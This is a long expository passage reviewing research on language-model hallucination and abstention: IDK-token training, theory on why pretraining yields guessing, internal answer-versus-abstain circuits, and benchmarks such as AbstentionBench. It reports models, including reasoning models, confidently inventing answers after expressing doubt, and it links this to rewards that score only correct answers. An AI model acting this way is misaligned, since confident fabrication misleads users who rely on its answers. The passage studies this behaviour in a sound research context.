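Training a model to reason at length can make it abstain less. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, compared two reasoning models with the models from which they were made, using 20 datasets that included SQuAD 2.0. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average when they should have. On mathematics problems with essential information removed, they often invented the missing information, and some gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding only correct answers encourages this. (Others look for signs of doubt inside the model, as in *Detecting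 (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025), which uses SQuAD 2.0 as one of its tests.)

Abstention is also harder with longer text. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models with questions about people, things or details missing from the documents they were given. The documents were generated from a database, so it was certain which facts were absent. With 32,000 tokens of text, the best model invented an answer 1.2% of the time, and the median model about 25%. With 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested invented answers at least 10% of the time, and GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7% to 70%.

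Roig also found that a model can be good at finding facts and still invent answers when the facts are missing. With 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions that required a fact from one document, but it made up answers to about half of the questions about absent information.

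## An "I don't know" token added to pretrained language models

Models differ in which facts they get wrong, so Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, used each model's own mistakes to label when it should abstain. They added an IDK ("I don't know") token to pretrained language models, then continued training them on more text similar to the original training data.

Any text shows which token comes next, so it supplies a correct answer at every step and nobody has to write questions. Dobler names this as one of the method's two new features, along with the token itself, in *What if AI admitted its weaknesses?*, an interview by the Hasso Plattner Institute, where Dobler and Cohen were doctoral students.

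Their largest model was Mistral 7B, released in 2023 and far weaker than current models. They trained it for 1,024 steps, each on 256 stretches of 4,096 tokens, for a total of about a billion tokens. The text came from The Pile, a large collection drawn mostly from the web.

### How the training target changes

In ordinary pretraining, the target at each step gives all the probability to the token that comes next in the text. Cohen and colleagues keep this target when the model's top prediction is correct. When it is wrong, they move part of the target to the IDK token:

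share moved = cap × [1 − p(correct token) / p(top token)]

They set the cap to one half. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.1 and the top token has 0.4. The share is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.1/0.4) = 0.375, so the correct token keeps 0.625 of the target. The loss for this step is

−0.625 × log p(correct token) − 0.375 × log p(IDK)

Training therefore raises the probability of the correct token and of IDK at the same time, and the model can still learn the fact.

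Cohen and colleagues call the share an "Uncertainty Factor", but it depends on how far the correct token is behind the top one, not on how unsure the model is:

| Situation | Correct token | Top token | Share moved to IDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.375 |
| Unsure, narrowly wrong | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Unsure but right | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

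Training shifts the most probability to the "I don't know" token when the model is confidently wrong, which is useful because a confidence threshold misses those mistakes. It shifts none when the model guesses correctly, even if the guess was lucky.

Because of the cap, the correct token always keeps more than half of the target. The IDK token can still become the model's top prediction, because the correct token changes from one sentence to the next while the IDK token stays the same. For example, a model with no information about certain people's birthplaces might give one large city a probability of 10% and ninety other places 1% each, matching how often each place is correct. For one person in ten, the city is correct and gets the whole target. For the others, 0.5 × (1 − 0.01/0.10) = 0.45 of the target moves to the IDK token. Averaged over everyone, the IDK token gets 0.9 × 0.45, or about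 41% of the target, compared with 10% for the city and about 0.6% for each other place. The model therefore learns to abstain on sentences about these people's birthplaces.

The formula moves less of the target when an uncertain model spreads probability almost evenly over the possible answers. If the model gave each month an 8% or 9% probability of being someone's birth month, a wrong guess would move at most about 6% of the target.

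### Two kinds of collapse

When Cohen and colleagues used the new loss without safeguards, the model learned to put most of the probability on the IDK token everywhere. This may be because, once IDK becomes the top prediction, the formula counts even a word the model would otherwise have predicted correctly as a mistake and moves more of the target to IDK. Without a cap, IDK's share of the target can approach one, leaving almost none for the correct word. Capping that share at one half leaves an easily predictable word with most of the target, so it can become the top prediction again.

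The second safeguard is an extra loss that applies only when the model's top prediction is correct:

−log[1 − p(IDK)]

The extra loss is about 0.1 if the IDK token has a probability of 0.1, and 2.3 if it has a probability of 0.9. In tests on Mistral 7B, the extra loss reduced needless abstention (abstaining on questions the original model answered correctly) without greatly reducing justified abstention. So did calculating the share from the model's probabilities instead of always moving a fixed share. Raising the cap produced more justified abstentions and slightly more needless ones.

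Even with both safeguards, training failed for the two smallest models, Pythia models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, because the probability they initially gave the new token was so small that it rounded to zero even in 32-bit arithmetic. The loss contains the logarithm of that probability, which has no finite value at zero, so the loss became very large and training made huge changes to the weights. The models' predictions flattened towards an equal probability for every token, and at the worst point the 160-million-parameter model got none of its predictions right. Both models recovered only partly.

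The 410-million-parameter model gave the IDK token a starting probability below 5 × 10⁻⁹, but this did not round to zero, and training did not diverge. At a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹, the IDK part of the loss in the first example would be 0.375 × 19.1, or about 7.2, compared with 1.4 for the correct token. Cohen and colleagues suggest starting the token with a higher probability, but they did not test this.

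### Results on short facts

Cohen and colleagues tested the models on completing factual sentences. They used three sets of facts from the LAMA collection and two sets of questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. GPT-4 rewrote the questions as unfinished sentences, so "Where was Michael Jackson born?" became "Michael Jackson was born in".

They compared the trained model with the untouched Mistral 7B and with three ways of making the untouched model abstain:

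- **Confidence threshold:** the system withholds the answer if its first token has too low a probability. The researchers chose the threshold on separate questions.
- **Self-evaluation:** the model answers, and then judges whether its completed sentence is true.
- **Semantic entropy:** the model answers several times, and a program groups the answers by meaning. The system abstains unless more than half of the answers fall into one group.

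The table gives precision, the share of given answers that were right, followed by recall, the share of all questions answered correctly. (Precision is 100% minus the risk, and recall divided by precision is the coverage.)

| Method | Google-RE | T-REx | SQuAD facts | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 48.1 / 48.1 | 71.2 / 71.2 | 45.8 / 45.8 | 52.0 / 52.0 | 35.5 / 35.5 |
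| Confidence threshold | 60.0 / 40.0 | 80.4 / 63.5 | 64.4 / 33.5 | 70.4 / 41.1 | 64.6 / 20.6 |
| Self-evaluation | 54.4 / 44.5 | 73.8 / 65.1 | 54.9 / 41.0 | 58.8 / 47.5 | 40.3 / 29.0 |
| Semantic entropy | 70.1 / 38.9 | 88.0 / 65.4 | 70.2 / 44.5 | 68.5 / 52.5 | 68.7 / 20.4 |
| IDK token | 71.1 / 40.6 | 88.5 / 65.5 | 72.0 / 44.3 | 72.5 / 52.0 | 78.1 / 20.5 |

The best result was on TriviaQA, where the model with the IDK token abstained on about 28% of the questions but answered as many correctly as before. Wrong answers fell from 48% of all questions to about 20%.

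On PopQA, precision rose more, but the model also lost more right answers. Wrong answers fell from 64.5% of all questions to about 6%, while right answers fell from 35.5% to 20.5%, a loss of more than two fifths. With a penalty of L for each wrong answer, it still scores higher than the original model whenever L is above about 0.26. Its F-score, which does not use a penalty, fell slightly on PopQA, from 35.5 to 32.5, but its average F-score over the five datasets rose from 50.5 to 55.0.

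New knowledge from the extra billion tokens of text does not explain the gain. Cohen and colleagues checked this by training another copy of Mistral 7B on the same text with the ordinary loss. That copy got 52.2% of TriviaQA and 35.2% of PopQA right, almost the same as the untouched model.

The IDK token had higher precision than the confidence threshold on all five sets, and its recall was higher on four and practically equal on PopQA. With the image classifiers, training on outliers without an extra output had worked about as well as an abstention class. Cohen and colleagues did not run the equivalent test, which would apply a confidence threshold to the ordinary probabilities of their trained model. Some of the gain might have remained without using the token to decide when to abstain.

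Semantic entropy came much closer, although it involves no training. On the three LAMA sets, its coverage was within two percentage points of the IDK token's, and the token's risk was only 0.5 to 1.8 points lower. The gap in precision was 4 points on TriviaQA and 9 on PopQA, where the IDK model also answered fewer questions. The token's practical advantage is speed, because the trained model answers each question once, while semantic entropy requires several answers.

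The approach also worked for other models and tests. On a group of harder benchmarks, including multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, Mistral 7B's average precision rose from 28.2% to 48.8% and its recall fell to 20.8%. A confidence threshold gave 45.0% precision and 18.5% recall. On Google-RE, BERT, the older model whose distilled version Kanber used, improved from 23.0% to 78.1% precision, while its recall fell from 23.0% to 15.9%. Among the Pythia models and Mistral, recall rose steadily with model size, but precision rose only slightly.

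### The errors that remained

Cohen and colleagues also read 200 wrong answers from each of three trained models, 40 from each set of questions, and compared them with the original models' answers:

| What happened | Mistral 7B | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 70M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer as before training | 68.5% | 59.5% | 52% |
| Right before, wrong now | 9% | 13.5% | 18.5% |
| Wrong before, differently wrong now | 6.5% | 12.5% | 22% |
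| Abstained in words, such as "unknown" | 16% | 14.5% | 7.5% |

About two thirds of Mistral's remaining errors were false answers that the training had not changed. Another 9% were new errors on questions the original model had answered correctly, which a threshold applied after the answer cannot cause. In another 16%, the model abstained in words instead of using its new token. These are not hallucinations, so the precision figures slightly understate how reliable its answers were.

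Even before an IDK token is added, a model may contain information about its likely errors that it does not use. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, found such information in the numbers that pass between a model's layers. For each set of questions, they trained a simple linear classifier to predict from these numbers whether the model's answer would be right. With the unmodified Mistral 7B, the classifier's predictions were correct 76% of the time on TriviaQA and 75% on PopQA, compared with 50% for random guessing.

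Cohen, Fahn and de Melo conclude that IDK training makes this signal significantly stronger, but their results are mixed. Using the best layer for each of 16 datasets, the classifier was more accurate for the IDK-trained model on 7 and less accurate on 9. Its accuracy rose to 83% on PopQA but fell to 69% on TriviaQA, and the average over all 16 fell from 69% to 67%. They base their conclusion on averages for each layer, which favour the trained model, particularly in the early layers. Better abstention on TriviaQA therefore doesn't seem to have come from a clearer internal signal, at least not one this classifier could detect. The training may instead have taught the model to act on the signal it already had.

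### Longer text

Completing "Michael Jackson was born in" takes only a few tokens, but in longer text the IDK token was so likely to appear somewhere that Cohen and colleagues had the program ignore it when they tested summarisation.

The IDK token is likely to appear somewhere in a long text even if it is rare at each step. If it had a 2% chance of appearing at each step, it would appear at least once in 87% of texts of 100 tokens. The training also treats many harmless choices as mistakes. After "The report was", the next word could reasonably be "long", "late" or "thorough". If the training text has "late" and the model's top prediction is "long", part of the target moves to the IDK token, even though the model isn't missing any fact. The token therefore partly reflects freedom of wording. Cohen and colleagues suggest applying the new loss only to selected tokens, such as names, and Dobler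 adds in the interview with HPI that stories and other creative writing have no defined right or wrong.

With the IDK token ignored, the trained model's summaries were almost as good as the original's. The scores below measure how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary:

| Texts | Untouched model | Same text, ordinary loss | IDK training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal documents | 17.5 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
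| Online posts | 14.1 | 14.1 | 14.0 |
| 5G specifications | 37.2 | 37.3 | 36.9 |

These scores show that the model kept its general ability after the training, but not that its summaries contained fewer false claims. The model couldn't use the token to abstain, and overlap with a reference doesn't measure factual accuracy.

### Changing when the token acts

Cohen and colleagues left training a model from scratch with an IDK token to future work, partly because of the cost. In the main follow-up, *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Huang, Feng and colleagues moved the method from pretraining to the shorter fine-tuning stage. They used the same formula, cap and extra loss with a "reject" token, and trained models on 10,000 short questions and 2,000 requests for longer answers, all based on Wikipedia.

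In their main tests, the model never outputs the reject token. A program follows up to eight candidate answers at once and scores each one as

log p(answer) − average over its tokens of log[1 / (1 − p(reject))]

A candidate answer therefore loses points if the model gave the reject token a high probability while generating that answer. This keeps the token from interrupting longer text, but the system now searches for a better answer instead of abstaining.

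The method improved all three tested models compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on PopQA rose from 32.3% to 39.0%, and the share of supported claims in its biographies rose from 25.0% to 29.8%. But these gains mostly made up for accuracy lost in fine-tuning. Before any fine-tuning, 33.1% of the claims in Llama 3 8B's biographies were supported. All three models wrote less accurate biographies than their original versions, and they beat those versions in only 5 of 12 comparisons on short questions.

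Huang and colleagues also used 500 PopQA questions to check whether the reject token was more probable when the model could not answer. The token's probability was below 0.1 for 75% of the questions the model could answer, and the token was among the three most probable for 78% of the others. The difference is clear, but a model that picks its most probable token abstains only when the reject token ranks first. In a separate test that allowed abstention, the method answered more known questions correctly and rejected more unknown ones than *R-Tuning* did.

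A model can also finish its answer before deciding whether to abstain. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a method in which the model attempts each training question five times. If all five attempts are wrong, the researchers add an IDK token to the end of the correct answer in the training data. After training, the model writes an answer and then adds the token if it has learned that such answers tend to be wrong. This worked better than putting the token first, which makes the model decide before it has written anything. A developer can also switch the token off and keep the answers.

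On HaluEval, a general-knowledge test, Llama 3.2 3B trained this way put the token on 11% of its right answers, and 92% of the answers it marked were wrong. Together with the model's accuracy of 29.8%, these figures imply that withholding the marked answers would leave a coverage of about 57% and reduce the risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, from 70% to 54%.

Training with IDK tokens slightly lowered the model's average accuracy on three tests, to 37.0% from the 39.2% it reached when trained on the same data without them. The paper reports higher accuracy than Huang and colleagues' method on four of five datasets and a tie on the fifth. However, it counts right answers that carry the IDK token as correct, while giving Huang and colleagues' method no credit for any response containing its token. If such answers are not counted for either method, Huang and colleagues' method has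 more right answers on all five datasets. On HaluEval, it gets 27.9% right and the newer method about 26.4%.

Testing each training question five times requires an answer key, which Cohen and colleagues' method did not need. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) also did without one. It trained six small models to abstain based on their own token probabilities and found no detectable difference from training with correctness labels.

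Another reason not to abstain at the first token of an answer is that uncertainty peaks there, and the model can often continue correctly once it is past that point, as *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) shows. When given the correct first token, 16 open models corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on answers of more than one token. The models rarely found that first token when answering directly, so abstaining would usually have prevented a false answer. But they solved most of the same questions when they could reason before answering. A system that treats the IDK token as a signal to reason longer, instead of abstaining immediately, could therefore recover some of these answers. Cohen and Dobler say they want to extend their method to use more computing time or outside sources when the model is uncertain.

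## Why language models guess although they can say "I don't know"

Language models provide a direct test of Kanber's view that networks hallucinate because they have no way to abstain. They can write "I don't know" without any added output, yet they often answer questions they should decline. Part of the explanation is mathematical. A model that learns to reproduce text will invent facts even if the text is free of errors and contains plenty of "I don't know". The rest of the explanation is what happens after this first stage of training.

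### Generating valid text and recognising it

In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues analyse pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They relate the model's error rate to the easier task of judging whether a given text is valid. A text is valid if it contains no falsehood, so "I don't know" always counts as valid.

The judging task is a test. Half of its texts come from the same source as the training text, which the analysis assumes to be free of errors, and half are random picks from all plausible false texts. Any language model can take the test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If there are E plausible false texts and V valid ones, the rule is to call a text valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Then

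error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the chance that the model generates a false text. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and how often those texts really occur.

The factor of two comes from false texts above the threshold. Each makes up 1/(2E) of the test, so misjudging it adds that much to the misjudgement rate. But the model generates that text with probability above 1/E, which adds at least twice as much to its error rate. The model can also misjudge a valid text by placing it below the threshold. If the model is calibrated, the texts below the threshold have the right total probability. Each valid text among them has a probability of at most 1/E, so together they account for at most V/E, and the rest of the probability must fall on false texts.

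Suppose someone asks for a birthday that the training text does not contain, although people who write about that birthday always give the date. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. A model with no information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, and so classifies them all as invalid. This is wrong for the true date, which makes up half of the test, so the misjudgement rate is 50%. The valid replies are the true date and "I don't know", so V is 2. With δ at zero, the error rate must be at least 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

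A model that always replies "I don't know" also misjudges the true date, but it never gives a false answer. The formula allows this because the model puts all its probability on a reply that people never give, which makes δ equal to 1. The lower bound on the rate of false answers is then negative, so any rate satisfies it.

Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. If the texts above the threshold had too much total probability, scaling them all down by the same factor would reduce the cross-entropy loss, and δ is the size of the loss's slope with respect to that factor. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, since even a model that gave every text the same probability would satisfy it.

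Missing facts are only one reason models misjudge validity. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered either "2" or "3" in all ten attempts. Counting letters is difficult partly because the model reads tokens such as "EEP" instead of individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word out and found one D. More computation can fix this kind of error, but it can't recover facts missing from the training text, such as a person's birthday.

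### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues then apply the inequality to arbitrary facts, whose answers follow no pattern. Each question has one right answer, picked at random from a list and independently of the other questions. The training text consists of N examples, each with a question and either its right answer or "I don't know". The seen-once rate, s, is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%, any model trained on this text has

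error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where W is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

The model may well have memorised the facts it saw once, but their number indicates how many facts are missing from the training text. If we remove one answered example at random from the text, the remaining text lacks the answer exactly when that example was the only one to give it. The seen-once rate is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next question has an answer the text never gave, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

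In the supplement, Kalai and colleagues complete the proof by imagining that someone picks the right answers to the unseen questions only after training. What the model learned can't depend on those answers, so it can do no better than chance at judging whether answers to these questions are valid. Doubling this 50% error rate gives an overall error rate about equal to the share of unseen questions.

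If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. How close the guarantee comes to 20% depends on the correction terms. For birthdays, 2/W is 2/364, or about half a percentage point, and the term with N shrinks as the training set grows. The supplement also constructs a calibrated model whose error rate is at most s − s/(M + 1) + 13/√N, where M is the largest number of wrong answers. With s at 20% and δ at zero, the two bounds are:

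| Training examples (N) | Any calibrated model errs on at least | The constructed model errs on at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

With only 100,000 examples, the lower bound is below zero and says nothing.

The 20% is a share of training examples, not of people. Suppose a million examples mention birthdays, with 200,000 people appearing once and 80,000 appearing ten times each. Then s is 20%, although 71% of the people appear only once. The error rate likewise gives more weight to people who appear more often.

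The constructed model shows why including "I don't know" in the training text does not stop a model from guessing. It memorises every answer it has seen. On an unseen question, it abstains as often as the text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. If half of the people who discuss a birthday write that they don't know it, the model abstains half the time and gives a random date the other half. Its abstention rate reflects how often the writers didn't know the answer, which has little to do with whether the model has learned it.

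The theorem applies equally to a worded "I don't know" and a dedicated token. A model that only fits its training text would misuse either one. The bound does not apply to the IDK token of Cohen and colleagues because their training moves probability to abstention where the model is wrong, even though the text states a fact.

The analysis assumes that the training text contains no errors, that test questions are as common as they were in training, and that each fact has only one wording. These assumptions favour the model, and Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when they fail. The analysis also assumes that answers follow no pattern, which is unfavourable to the model, since a model that can infer a fact from related facts could do better than the bound.

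The bound also does not explain some hallucinations. Country capitals appear many times in training text, so s is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. But books and articles also tend to appear several times, and invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that networks store titles less reliably than a database would. They also cite an empirical study by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the link between hallucination, seen-once facts and calibration.

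### Why hallucination is not inevitable

The theorem applies to models that reproduce the frequencies of their training text, which a finished chatbot doesn't have to do. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that combines a calculator with a database of questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it is a very poor model of what people write. In OpenAI's announcement, Kalai and colleagues call it a misconception that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

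After pretraining, chatbots go through further training that can reward good replies instead of typical ones, and this can make them less calibrated. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained GPT-4's probabilities closely matched how often its choices were right, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its outputs. GPT-4 still hallucinated after this loss of calibration. A miscalibrated model can guess either more or less often than its training text would suggest.

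A model can give up calibration in this sense and still judge its own answers accurately. For example, it could correctly estimate that a date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right and therefore never state it. Its output would then differ from the training text, in which people do state dates.

Kalai and colleagues argue that later training has not removed guessing because the usual tests reward it. They reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might earn a 3 or 4 as an unhelpful reply, while a fair answer containing hallucinations earns a 5 or 6. The review shows that models have an incentive to guess, but it doesn't show how much of any model's guessing comes from that incentive. The experiment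 with stated penalties, described earlier, is better evidence that scoring rules affect behaviour.

### The balance between answering and abstaining

A model could also answer an impossible question because it has no internal sign that the question is impossible. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: SQuAD 2.0, KUQ (which includes questions that have no definitive answer) and MuSiQue (questions that require several documents, some with a necessary document removed).

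Before a model writes anything, it has a score for every token that could come first. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tokens into those that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Insufficient evidence", and all the others. They then calculated

margin = highest score of an answering token − highest score of an abstaining token

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time.

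They measured how well the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions using the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so guessing at random would give 0.5. If two answerable questions have margins of 5 and 1, and two unanswerable ones have margins of 3 and −2, the answerable question has the higher margin in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

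The average AUROC was 0.811, and all 30 combinations of model and dataset were above chance, from 0.640 to 0.913. The models therefore had information about which questions were unanswerable. Yet on average, 27% of the unanswerable questions had a positive margin. This is possible because the AUROC depends only on the order of the margins. Adding 10 to every margin would make the model answer almost everything without changing the AUROC.

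*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap in reasoning models, which fail to abstain even when their internal states indicate that a problem is unsolvable.

#### Locating the circuit

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes its token scores, so the margin can be split into contributions from individual components. Nguyen and colleagues gave each component an adjustable gate that could scale its output down to zero. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then repeated the training twice, once while pushing every gate towards open and once while pushing every gate towards closed. The components whose gates resisted the push make up what they call the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of the components.

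The components that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining. Over the first 80% of the layers, the margin in favor of answering grew, even on questions where the model eventually abstained. It then fell sharply on those questions, but on unanswerable questions that the model answered, it kept rising until about 90% of the way through. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the correction towards abstaining comes late and is often too weak.

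They tested this by amplifying each group of components. They also trained a small classifier to decide whether to abstain based on the circuit's contributions. The table gives the average error rates. The figure marked with an asterisk is calculated from the classifier's accuracy by assuming that half of the questions are unanswerable, an assumption that fits the other averages.

| Condition | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions withheld |
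|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model, using the margin | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Answer-promoting components amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting components amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Classifier reading the circuit | about 25%* | 12.7% |

Amplifying the components that promote abstention had much the same effect as moving a threshold. It prevented some false answers but withheld about as many correct ones. The first row also complicates the conclusion that the correction is too weak, because the unchanged models wrongly abstained about as often as they wrongly answered. Strengthening the correction for every question would not have made them better at distinguishing questions they should answer from questions they should not.

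When Nguyen and colleagues removed the answer-promoting components, 31.7% of decisions switched from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% switched the other way, which is the opposite of what the components' name suggests. They explain that these components also carry much of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

The classifier raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4%. HaMI, an existing detector that uses a model's full internal state, averaged 79.2%. A classifier using the same number of randomly chosen components reached only 69.4%, so the gain depends on the circuit. Most of the gain came from fewer needless abstentions, and false answers to unanswerable questions fell by only about five points. On two datasets the classifier was not trained on, its average gain was 6.9 points.

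These results concern unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues did not study false answers to answerable ones, such as the birthday question.

#### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a circuit that one of the company's Claude models used to recognise entities. The model declined to answer by default, because internal features that stand for "can't answer" were active unless features that respond to known people and things suppressed them. A model like this can hallucinate when a person's name is familiar enough to suppress the default but the model has not learned the fact in question, such as the person's birthday.

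This seems to be the opposite of the pattern Nguyen and colleagues found, in which the push to answer builds up first. The two studies examined different models and mostly different kinds of question, so both accounts may be right. In both accounts, the model already has a mechanism for abstaining, and the error comes from how strongly other signals compete with it.

### Larger models and reasoning models

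Larger models don't seem to abstain better, although we would expect them to if the problem were a lack of knowledge or ability. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with AbstentionBench, which contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with no mention of the dog's weight. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained on almost the same share of these questions on average. A small language model graded the responses, and its grades matched human labels 88% of the time, so the benchmark may miss small differences.

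More recent work has also found little link between a model's size and how well it abstains. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports that AbstentionBench scores differed by only a few points between models of 4 and 32 billion parameters. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*, including 300 about features that players' documentation covered only after a cut-off date. Larger models answered more of the answerable questions correctly, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with abstaining on the unanswerable ones.

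The type of training matters more. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, whose developers published a version of the model from each stage of training after pretraining. Abstention mostly improved as the model learned from example replies and then from preferences between replies. It got worse in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct. This is more direct evidence than the benchmark review for the claim that rewarding only right answers encourages guessing. But abstention on questions with missing context had already dropped sharply in the first stage.

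#### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning models get much of their training from rewards of this kind, and in the AbstentionBench comparison described earlier, two of them abstained less than the models they were made from. Giving one of them, s1.1, more room to reason raised its accuracy, but its abstention on mathematics problems stayed the same or fell. More reasoning had mixed effects on OpenAI's o1.

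*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth et al., 2026) compared six reasoning models with their ordinary versions. The reasoning models had a larger gap between their accuracy on answerable questions and their accuracy at abstaining, though better answers could account for part of that gap. All the reasoning models also abstained less accurately than the 83 people whose responses the researchers analysed. The models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but continued reasoning afterwards.

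Thakur and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same 13 models, so differences in training could not explain the results. Without access to documents, reasoning significantly reduced abstention in eight models and increased it in none. Many of the lost abstentions became claims that the thing asked about didn't exist. For example, when asked how much protection copper horse armor gives in a video game, a model would deny that the item existed, although it had been added to the game. The finding depends on counting such unsupported denials as false answers rather than abstentions. When the models could consult documents, the effect of reasoning varied from model to model.

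### Giving models an explicit option

A multiple-choice test can offer abstention as an answer, which is close to adding an abstention class. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, 2026) gave eight recent models 194 questions about Arctic science, each with the option "I abstain from answering". One version of the test included the right answer among the other four options. The second version replaced it with a wrong answer, so abstaining was the only correct choice.

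When the right answer was among the options, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, so most models hardly used abstention to indicate that the right answer was missing.

The increase is small partly because of gaps in the model's knowledge. A model that doesn't know the answer can't detect when it is missing, and should abstain in both versions. Wilcox and colleagues count that abstention in the first version as an error, but it would be correct under the definitions used for unknown facts. Lack of knowledge doesn't justify Terra's answers in the second version, where every answer it chose was false.

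Telling a model when to abstain often has a larger effect. On AbstentionBench, a system prompt that described when to abstain increased abstention without causing many more needless abstentions. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested robot-planning models on 6,069 instructions that they should not carry out, such as handing over an object that wasn't there. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview declined 16.5% of them by default and 93.6% with the best prompting method. Every instruction called for abstention, so the test did not measure needless refusals.

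Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, measured both sides. They gave Qwen3 reasoning models 744 questions from mathematics, history and science, with and without a prompt to answer if the question was answerable and to abstain if not. They also trained each model to imitate a copy of itself that had the prompt, using a single problem about the cost of a phone call with the initial rate left out. After ten training steps, they tested the model without the prompt:

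| Model | Correctly abstained: no prompt | With prompt | After training | Correctly answered: no prompt | With prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.5% | 69.6% | 64.1% | 84.7% | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.0% | 74.8% | 86.1% | 90.6% | 90.3% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% | 78.7% | 85.9% | 92.1% | 90.0% | 89.1% |

The first three columns are shares of the unanswerable questions, and the last three are shares of the answerable ones. (A model that never finished reasoning also failed, so not every failure was a false answer.)

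One phone-call problem can't have taught the models how to spot missing information in history or graduate-level science, so they must have been able to do much of this already. Before training on the problem, even when Qwen3-4B stated in its reasoning that a premise was missing, it invented an answer more than 40% of the time. When Li and Gu restored the missing rate and trained Qwen3-4B on the complete problem instead, it correctly abstained on only 45.8% of the unanswerable questions, slightly less than before training. The choice of incomplete problem also mattered, since two of the six others they tried produced almost no improvement.

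## Training language models to abstain, compared with a confidence threshold

Li and Gu needed only one incomplete problem to make a model abstain far more often, but their method suits questions with missing information. A question about an unknown fact looks complete, so a developer first has to find out which facts the model lacks. The two main ways to train a model to abstain are fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples that show when to abstain, and reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's own replies.

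A simpler alternative is selective answering, which withholds any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold applied outside the model. Abstention training is worth the extra effort only if it has lower risk than selective answering at the same coverage.

### Fine-tuning on a model's own mistakes

*R-Tuning* (2023) builds its training examples by having the model answer each training question once and using a program to check the answer against the key. The simplest version replaces the correct answer with an expression of uncertainty wherever the model was wrong. The main version keeps the correct answer in every example and adds "I am sure" if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. Both versions fix these labels before training starts, so if the model learns a fact from an example marked "I am unsure", that example still trains it to be unsure of the fact.

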